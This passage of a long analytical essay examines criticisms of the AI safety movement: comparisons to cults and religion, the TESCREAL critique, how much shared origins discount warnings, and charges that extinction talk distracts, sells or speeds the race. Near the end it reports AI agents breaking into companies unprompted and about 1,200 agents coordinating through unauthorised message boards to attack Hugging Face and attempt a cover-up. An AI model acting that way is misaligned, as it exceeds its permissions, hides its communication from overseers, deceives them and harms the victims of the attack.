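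Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. Moise (2026) reports in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* that LaSota denies a federal charge of illegally possessing guns and ammunition and asked at a hearing on 12 November to go without a lawyer.

None of the victims had anything to do with building AI. The Zizians are evidence that a few people took rationalist habits of thought to a lethal extreme, but they did not kill anybody to stop superintelligence. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's house in April 2026 is closer to an example of violence with that motive, but he was not part of their group.

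### Joining, leaving and disagreeing

Scholars of high-control groups pay less attention to strange beliefs than to what a group does to its members. Robert Jay Lifton's *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), a classic study of people who had been through Communist indoctrination in China, lists eight criteria, the first of which is control over what members hear and whom they talk to. The popular use of "cult" is looser. Spencer Greenberg, host of the Clearer Thinking podcast, guessed on the show that people have five to ten traits in mind and start calling a group "cult-y" once it has three or four. Rationalists easily reach that number, with their unusual shared beliefs and a charismatic founder. Closed membership, severe consequences for leaving and punishment of dissent are stricter tests.

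Membership in the wider community looks open. Anyone can read LessWrong, comment on it or go to a Solstice, and there is no initiation. Brennan concedes that the community is often hostile to outsiders, but the journalist Tom Chivers talked in person with many of its best-known members for *The AI Does Not Hate You*, which Aaronson describes in *Book Review* as the first book about the community. Yudkowsky would answer only Chivers's technical questions, by Skype. The Zizians, by contrast, cut themselves off from their friends.

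How much people lose by leaving depends on how involved they are. A programmer in Ohio who reads the essays loses nothing, but somebody in Berkeley whose landlord, employer and closest friends all belong to the community stands to lose a great deal, even if nobody threatens them. Brennan's interviewees said that the people who came to harm were often those with nowhere else to go. Émile Torres, a philosopher, left the longtermist part of the movement, became its best-known critic, and has since received death threats and harassment. Brennan condemns them and points out that no significant thinker in the movement supports such behaviour, and that critics of almost anything receive threats online. Those points are fair, but they would do little to reassure someone thinking of leaving.

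The comparison to a cult is weakest on the punishment of dissent. Holden Karnofsky published his attack on Yudkowsky's institute on LessWrong itself in 2012, and later led the field's main funder. Paul Christiano and Alex Turner argued against Yudkowsky's central claims and remained in good standing. Members' estimates of the danger run from about 1% to near-certainty, a wider range than one would expect from a shared creed. Brennan adds that Yudkowsky has stayed out of community-building, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and seldom tells his followers to do anything. The clearest counterexample is his ban on discussing Roko's basilisk, which was censorship, though it covered a single topic on a website and he eventually lifted it.

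Money can discourage dissent more quietly, because a young researcher who depends on one foundation may hesitate to say that the worry it was founded on is mistaken. That pressure has probably eased. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of grants and publications, found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere began funding what had been "a one-donor field". Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups. But some of the officials who spend the new public money may well come from the same circles, which Duncan would regard as the central problem.

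The wider community resembles a religion in its rituals and a close-knit profession in how it shares out jobs, but it has little control over its members. A few of its offshoots did have a lot of control, at least for a time, and calling them all cults makes the harm in those offshoots harder to see.

### How the ideas travel

Academic critics focus mostly on the ideas and the institutions that spread them. Sociologists use "epistemic culture" for the practices by which a group of experts decides what counts as knowledge. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues applied the term to this field in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They traced how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety came to form one outlook, and identified four ways it spreads: careers advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

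Each of these has an ordinary counterpart in other fields. Cancer research, for example, also has careers advice and prizes. Ahmed is interested in how this movement differs. In an abstract for a talk on the project, published by Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), she describes a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". Entrants in a forecasting contest, for example, answer a factual question about when machines will match people, but they may enter because they believe humanity's survival depends on the answer, and a funder may have offered the prize for the same reason.

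This kind of study can show how a belief spread, but not whether it is true. Ahmed and her colleagues also chose to examine only one community in depth, so we cannot tell from their work whether AI safety is more insular than its rivals. Researchers who study present harms such as bias also coauthor papers mostly with people on their own side.

The field did develop unusually far from universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers escaped academia's baggage and perhaps lost some of its strengths. An essay on LessWrong may get dozens of sharp comments within a day, faster than any journal could review it. But the commenters have usually read the same earlier essays, while a journal editor can send a paper to a reviewer who thinks the whole subject is silly.

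Torres and Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, make a broader accusation. They coined "TESCREAL" for seven outlooks they treat as one bundle: transhumanism (improving people through technology), extropianism and cosmism (spreading new kinds of minds through space), singularitarianism (expecting superhuman intelligence fairly soon), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics). They argue that the bundle drives the race to build AGI and has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics. Torres calls it a new secular religion in which people build their own heaven. The Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026) quotes Gebru as calling the AI industry something like a collection of cults, with preachers of the end and believers who follow them blindly.

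Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts part of this. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are to blame for deaths, but both assume that human minds are nothing special and that the future will soon be very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who quarrel constantly but would both seem to a medieval peasant like people who believe in elections. But Torres tends to treat people who share some premises as if they shared all seven beliefs. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to settle the stars or live forever.

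Torres's most serious argument is that if the worst thing about extinction is that trillions of future people would never be born, then almost any harm to people alive now could seem justified to prevent it. Brennan replies that the worry about AI does not depend on future people. That is correct as arithmetic. If AI had a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive within thirty years, the expected toll would be 800 million deaths without counting anybody unborn. In Brennan's view, Torres and the longtermists really disagree about how likely that is. If the chance were one in a million, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, and only a longtermist would still put the problem first.

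Brennan is less convincing about how the ideas work in practice. Few people act on thought experiments about trillions of lives, and effective altruists condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud. But Brennan's own essay on the troubled groups describes people who accepted great harm because the stakes seemed to outweigh it. Torres identifies a real danger in this reasoning, though the examples mostly involve small groups and Bankman-Fried.

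### What a shared origin proves

Even if rationalism were a religion with Yudkowsky as its prophet, the claim that a superintelligence might escape control would be no less likely to be true. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy and on working out dates from the Bible, and nobody judges his law of gravitation by either. Yudkowsky's motives don't settle the question either. Gareth Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, thinks Yudkowsky has confused a human obsession with death with a fear of a "techno-deity". Even if he has, the danger could still be real.

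Origins do matter when the argument rests on agreement, as it does whenever somebody says that we should worry because so many insiders are worried. Bayes's rule says how much agreement is worth. Multiply the odds that the danger is real by how much likelier the warning would be if it were real than if it were not. Take ten people, each twice as likely to warn if the danger is real, who make up their minds separately. Together they multiply the odds by

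2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

A listener who started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, should end up at about 91%. If nine of the ten repeat what the first one said, the odds only double, and the listener should end up at about 2%.

Most real cases fall in between, because people who read Yudkowsky usually still think for themselves. If each of the nine followers checks enough to contribute a factor of 1.2, the ten together multiply the odds by about 10. Turner, who came to reject much of Yudkowsky's reasoning, is one follower who checked. Coxon and Evan Hubinger are harder to count. Talking Points Memo's columnist, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that Coxon spent formative years among rationalists in London, and Hubinger once worked at Yudkowsky's institute, so Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon was weaker evidence than a stranger's would have been. But Hubinger's alignment work gives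 him evidence of his own.

People who examine the question and do not warn also provide evidence. Suppose each person who examines it has a 40% chance of warning if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not. Each person who does not warn then multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Ten independent warners and twenty equally independent people who did not warn would together multiply the odds by only about 3. Newspapers usually report only the warnings, so a survey that reaches everyone is better evidence than a list of signatures. The discount for shared sources applies to reassurance too. Executives whose companies all sell AI or the chips that run it are not independent of one another when they say there is nothing to fear.

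Some warnings about AI arose independently of the network, including Turing's in 1951 and Wiener's in 1960, both before Yudkowsky was born. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* uses Wiener's essay to argue that fear of domination is inherent in how people conceive of AI, so some of these early warnings may also share a common source that predates the network. I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge reached the idea of an intelligence explosion without the community's help, but Yudkowsky built on their work, so his concern isn't independent of theirs. Bill Joy traced his unease to meeting Ray Kurzweil in 1998.

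Hinton and Bengio became afraid of AI mainly because of what they saw in their own field, and many researchers with no connection to LessWrong apparently did too. In Field's 2025 survey, half the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although most were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence". Torres, who thinks the movement is dangerous, also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

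## The charge that extinction talk distracts or sells

Critics who compare the AI safety movement to a religion are interested in where its warnings come from, while others care more about the warnings' effects. They say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, that companies use it to sell products and win favourable rules, and that it speeds up the AI race it is meant to slow. Critics often make all three charges in the same article, but each needs its own evidence.

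Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made the distraction charge at the end of March 2023, in a reply to the pause letter. They accepted a number of the letter's recommendations, according to *Future Shock*, an essay on AI governance. But they thought the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted readers from exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media and the concentration of power. That June, a *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* criticises, urged readers to stop talking about AI doomsday. Bender and Alex Hanna also made the distraction charge in Scientific American, and complained that too much AI research comes from companies or from academics with industry money. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, Lennard (2026) argued in The Intercept, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, that extinction talk is a convenient way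 to avoid known harms, whatever the executives believe. Even Ethan Mollick, who is enthusiastic about AI, made the same complaint, according to Mills (2026) in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*.

Andrew Ng, who once compared fear of evil AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, is the best-known advocate of the charge that extinction talk is marketing. AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, makes the same charge. Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), combines it with the charge that extinction talk is a distraction. PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes Dylan Baker, a DAIR engineer, calling the 2023 extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

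Gary Marcus and the writer Casey Mock argue that the warnings sped AI up. This fits poorly with the charge that the warnings are marketing. Marcus thinks the people giving them mostly had good intentions, and that they wanted to slow AI down and failed, whereas Ng thinks the companies are getting what they wanted.

### Whether readers lose interest in present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test of the distraction charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and questioned 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

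Each person saw five headlines with their opening lines, except for a control group that saw none. One group read only about AI as a catastrophe for humanity, another only about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another only about benefits. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups. People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

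The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The adjusted *P* is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, raised to account for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
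| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

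The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also went up, though only the February increase is clearly more than chance. In June, people in every group thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May, about 5% of the scale. The critics would predict such a drop, since a biased hiring program may well seem less important to someone who has just read about human extinction. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment found a slight rise instead. In May each person rated only one statement of each kind, which makes the result noisier. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, some results will look striking by chance, in either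 direction.

People who worry about extinction welcomed the result. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It also noted that Hoes had announced the result with the phrase "sci-fi doom", so she was hardly biased in favour of the people whose view she had supported.

The experiments don't fully support the post's conclusion. They measured opinions straight after a few minutes' reading, while the critics are worried about years of coverage. A person can also rate every risk a 10, so the ratings don't show which risks people would neglect when they can't attend to everything. The first two experiments did ask people to rank risks and sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but the main text of the article reports effects only for the ratings.

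Evidence from outside the laboratory points the same way, however. In ABC's poll of October 2026, after six weeks of extinction headlines, Americans still put extinction last among the risks they rated high, well behind hacking and lost jobs. Lennard suspected that the warnings had come just as opposition to data centres was growing, but about two-thirds of Americans in the same poll opposed new ones. Existential risks also made up a small part of news coverage. In Allaham and colleagues' count of news from 27 countries, 7.24% of the articles that reported a harm mentioned them. Even if each of those articles had displaced one about a present harm, there would have been at most 8% more articles about present harms without them.

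### Money, searches and laws

Critics who say extinction talk distracts mostly mean that it distracts institutions. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the argument as a list of premises and checked each one. The premises are that extinction talk increases hype and investment, puts technology executives in charge of the policy debate, lets companies frame that debate around the future, and draws politicians' proposals towards future systems, and the conclusion is that present harms therefore go unaddressed.

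They found little support for any of it. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT explained both the money and the worry. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophic risks. They conceded that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing bias from training data may do nothing to stop a system escaping control. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, and the argument relies more on well-chosen examples than on counting. But critics of extinction talk had offered even less evidence for the distraction charge, which was theirs to support.

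In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Ford's grants to DAIR were $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Both groups were therefore receiving more per year from Ford just after the first big wave of extinction warnings. Foundations plan grants months ahead, however, so some of these decisions may date from before the wave. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

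Google searches show a similar pattern. After controlling for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.4 standard deviations in searches for Emily Bender and 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3, and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. For most other topics, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is surely false, since a single big news story can do so. The effects are also small. A rise of 0.3 would take a topic from an average week to one busier than about 62% of weeks.

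The record in policy is more mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. At Britain's summit the next month, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is probably the critics' best example of a public body dropping a present harm in favour of more dramatic ones.

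But Donald Trump, who calls extinction warnings a hoax, revoked the Biden order, including its provisions on discrimination, on his first day back in office. People concerned about bias lost far more from that decision than from any summit's agenda.

The distraction charge is about how lawmakers and their staff spend their time, which none of these figures measures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, leaves agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure documented harms. Researchers could measure lawmakers' attention by counting hearings, staff hours or clauses in bills. So far, most of the measurements count against the distraction charge, though some anecdotes support it.

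### What a sincere company would do

Ng set out the marketing charge most fully at a summit in New Delhi in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), he thinks companies promote fear of AI to get talked about, to persuade investors that the technology must be powerful, and to persuade governments to restrict freely downloadable models that compete with ones that cost billions to train. He had made the last point in 2023, when he called fear of extinction "a weapon for lobbyists", according to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*. The investor Steve Eisman, who made a fortune from the 2008 crash, agrees. He says in Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* that the companies know nothing protects them from competitors and are manufacturing a crisis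 to get regulation that would protect them.

We can test these theories by looking at how companies behave. A company using its warnings as advertising would keep them vague, attach them to products and fight any rule that cost it money. A company that meant its warnings would sometimes lose money by acting on them, and would support rules that restricted it as much as its rivals.

Some of the companies' conduct does look like advertising. Sam Altman was pitching OpenAI's products to energy utilities in the summer of 2026 when he warned them that AI might attack the grid, according to Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026). Anthropic's statement that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws was a warning, but it could also serve as advertising. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause while he was setting up his own AI company, xAI. Kayser-Bril points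 out in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (AlgorithmWatch, 2026) that none of the executives who signed kept to the pause.

Other conduct is harder to explain as advertising. Anthropic held back Mythos, and Altman put off OpenAI's sale of shares, which no company does to please investors. Lennard, who has no sympathy for the executives, notes that AI stocks fell during the September alarm, though one bad week for shares can have many causes. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that restrictive agreements kept staff from taking safety concerns to regulators. A company that profited from public fear would have little reason to stop its staff from raising concerns, unless it wanted to control which concerns became public.

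Lobbying is a better test because it would differ between the two commercial motives. A company that wanted rules to hurt its competitors would lobby for them, while one that wanted only publicity would warn loudly in public and resist rules in private. OpenAI fits the second description fairly well. In 2022 it told European officials that its general-purpose models should not count as high-risk in themselves, and in 2024 it opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Its president, Greg Brockman, later helped fund a political committee with more than $100 million to spend against strict state laws.

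Anthropic, by contrast, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and in 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation. It may have been sincere or may have wanted to burden rivals, so the content of the rules matters. The California bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have exempted small companies and university groups but not Anthropic. However, it would also have covered large free models such as Meta's, so Ng's suspicion isn't baseless. He has interests too, since his companies teach people to use AI and benefit when it is cheap and widespread.

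Kayser-Bril compares the AI companies to the tobacco firms whose executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer every finding with a call for more research. He argues that AI companies do something new by shouting about future dangers to make present ones look small. He thinks it more likely that each company saw how well the story worked than that they secretly agreed to tell it. His main evidence is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In a speech in September 2023, she repeated the extinction statement and moments later praised the American companies' voluntary rules. She afterwards pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. But the EU passed the Act in 2024, with rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying many of those rules, citing competitiveness.

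The tobacco example can also support the opposite conclusion. If companies nearly always play down the dangers of what they sell, then a company that plays them up is unusual, and sincerity is one possible reason. Nvidia and Meta, which sell AI or give it away, would gain as much as anyone from talk of its power, yet they dismiss the danger.

People can believe a warning and also profit from it. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that for some the warning may be marketing "at least in part". She was more troubled that the executives who decide how much risk to take bear less of it than everyone else. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that the industry has told the story of its own genius so well that it now believes it. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff had called the 2023 statement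 a bluff, but he wrote "They mean well. Most of them." when PopSci asked him to sum up its signatories.

### Staff who expect the worst and stay

Some critics argue that employees would stop if they really thought their work might kill everyone. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (11 November 2026), Wennerberg instead assumes the researchers' fear is sincere. Without judging whether it is justified, Wennerberg asks why they have so much trouble convincing people that they feel it.

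Wennerberg answers that these researchers don't behave like frightened people. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate that AI might kill everyone as if he were passing on a curious fact. Buck Shlegeris wrote in a long, carefully qualified post that there was perhaps a 20% chance that within a year AI would have left his readers dead, enslaved or caught up in the resulting damage. Most people who believed that, Wennerberg writes, would be out of their minds. Nobody doubts the sincerity of the protest group Stop AI, some of whose members chained themselves to OpenAI's gates and lived in homeless shelters. Wennerberg suspects that the calm researchers also find the apocalypse a little thrilling, partly because they write little about a future without superintelligence but describe in loving detail a party in 2040 to count down to its arrival.

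Their calm tone probably does make some people doubt them. In the Politico poll, only about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction meant it. But calm is poor evidence of insincerity, since many people stay calm while doing dangerous or frightening work. The suggestion about thrills is a guess about other people's minds, and people can enjoy imagining a disaster that is really coming.

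Whether it makes sense to stay depends on the job. A 10% chance of extinction means an expected toll of 800 million deaths. A researcher who accepts that estimate, and whose safety work lowers the danger by one part in a million, saves 800 lives on average, which is a strong reason not to resign. By the same arithmetic, an engineer who raises the danger by one part in a million by making models more powerful causes 800 deaths on average. The argument is therefore a reason for Hubinger, who works on alignment, to stay if his work helps, but it would not have been a reason for Coxon, who worked on pretraining and left.

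Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic also stayed because they trusted nobody else to build superintelligence first. People at any company can say the same about its rivals, and if they all reason this way, they will race each other even if they are all sincere.

### Whether the warnings feed the race

Marcus wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who said AGI was imminent gave the companies free publicity and convinced the White House that language models were vital to the nation. He quotes Mock, who thinks the warners treated officials as game pieces that would respond sensibly to careful arguments, and forgot about people like Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary. When Dario Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones, Hegseth turned to Altman, who signed a looser contract. Marcus blames this "perhaps in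 part" on the hype.

The evidence is strongest for the founding of the companies. In a May 2015 email that became public in a lawsuit between them, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. OpenAI was founded within months. In 2021 Amodei and others who had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic. Both companies were started partly out of fear of a careless rival.

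It is harder to say how much the warnings sped up AI development. Google, whose researchers had invented the network design behind today's chatbots, kept its own chatbot from the public until ChatGPT's success pushed it to release one. If fear of Google helped create OpenAI, the warnings probably brought the public race forward by at least a year or so.

Marcus's case about governments is weaker. In 2017, China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and five months before the pause letter. Both governments wanted the technology before extinction made headlines. Hegseth's quarrel with Amodei was over surveillance and drones, which a military would want whether or not superintelligence is coming. Extinction talk could still have had some effect, because a politician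 can accept that AI will be enormously powerful and ignore the warning that it will kill everyone. Trump seems to think this way, since he dismisses the danger and insists on winning the race with China.

People who make this charge also assume that the companies did not deserve the attention. Marcus wrote in the summer of 2025 that forecasts of AGI within two or three years did not "pass the sniff test", and that he could hardly find a field in which language models acted without human help. Those years have not passed, so he may yet be right about AGI, but he was too dismissive of the models' ability to act alone. By the next summer, agents were breaking into companies without anybody telling them to, and AI was doing a growing share of AI research. People who said in 2023 that these systems would soon be very important were right, even if saying so helped the companies.

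Marcus still objects to extinction talk. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told CNN viewers not to worry about extinction by 2030 and said that constant end-of-the-world talk had made matters worse. But he liked Coxon's thread for revealing how people at the leading companies think, and he defended Coxon against people spreading lies about him.

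### Replies, and a position between the camps

The July break-ins made it harder to separate present harms from speculative ones. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that independent researchers, asked by OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, found that some 1,200 agents had coordinated through message boards they had built without permission. Tens of thousands of messages recorded the attack and an attempted cover-up. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The attack did the kind of present harm that critics ask people to concentrate on, and it was also the best evidence yet for worrying about loss of control.

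The Nation's article is a reply from the left, where the marketing charge has been most popular. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* had earlier quoted the same magazine's claim that AI knows things only as a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5. Transformer argued that left-wing writers treated this as settling what AI could ever do, and so left the subject to the right. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* made a similar point about critics who assumed that Coxon was only trying to scare people. It found the reaction too comfortable for those who already distrust the industry, though it also called the insiders' probability estimates "bullshitting and spitballing".

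Ng saw the same break-in as a set of engineering problems. Aircraft were never perfectly controllable, he said in New Delhi, but engineers kept finding faults and fixing them until flying became safe. That describes well how companies have handled the summer's incidents, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument, which is about a failure that nobody would survive to fix.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, side with neither camp. They chart views of AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the things that slow its effects, such as regulation, habits and organisations. Many AI executives score high on the first and low on the second, because they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology itself, have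 similar scores. People who want to protect existing professions and institutions from AI tend to score low on the first and high on the second. Kapoor and colleagues want to score high on both, and they announced a research organisation, STABL, to pursue that approach.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic answers that drugs need clinical trials, which take years. They think the sceptic is right but should also ask whether people can make trials faster without making them unsafe. Their view grew out of the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and rejected the idea that it is a separate species. Kapoor and colleagues now take the automation of AI research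 seriously enough to test for it, and the two agent-written papers that reviewers rejected were among their first results.

This position greatly eases the dispute over distraction. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, a society's ability to absorb attacks and accidents, the most neglected defence against AI's risks, and much of it protects against several dangers at once. For example, a hospital that fixes flaws in its software is safer from both criminals now and runaway AI agents later.

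The weak point in their argument is speed. Adoption is slow where somebody has to give permission, as in medicine, but causing harm often requires no permission. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. If attacks can spread as fast as software while defences wait for committee approval, the bottlenecks that delay AI's benefits may do little to delay its dangers.
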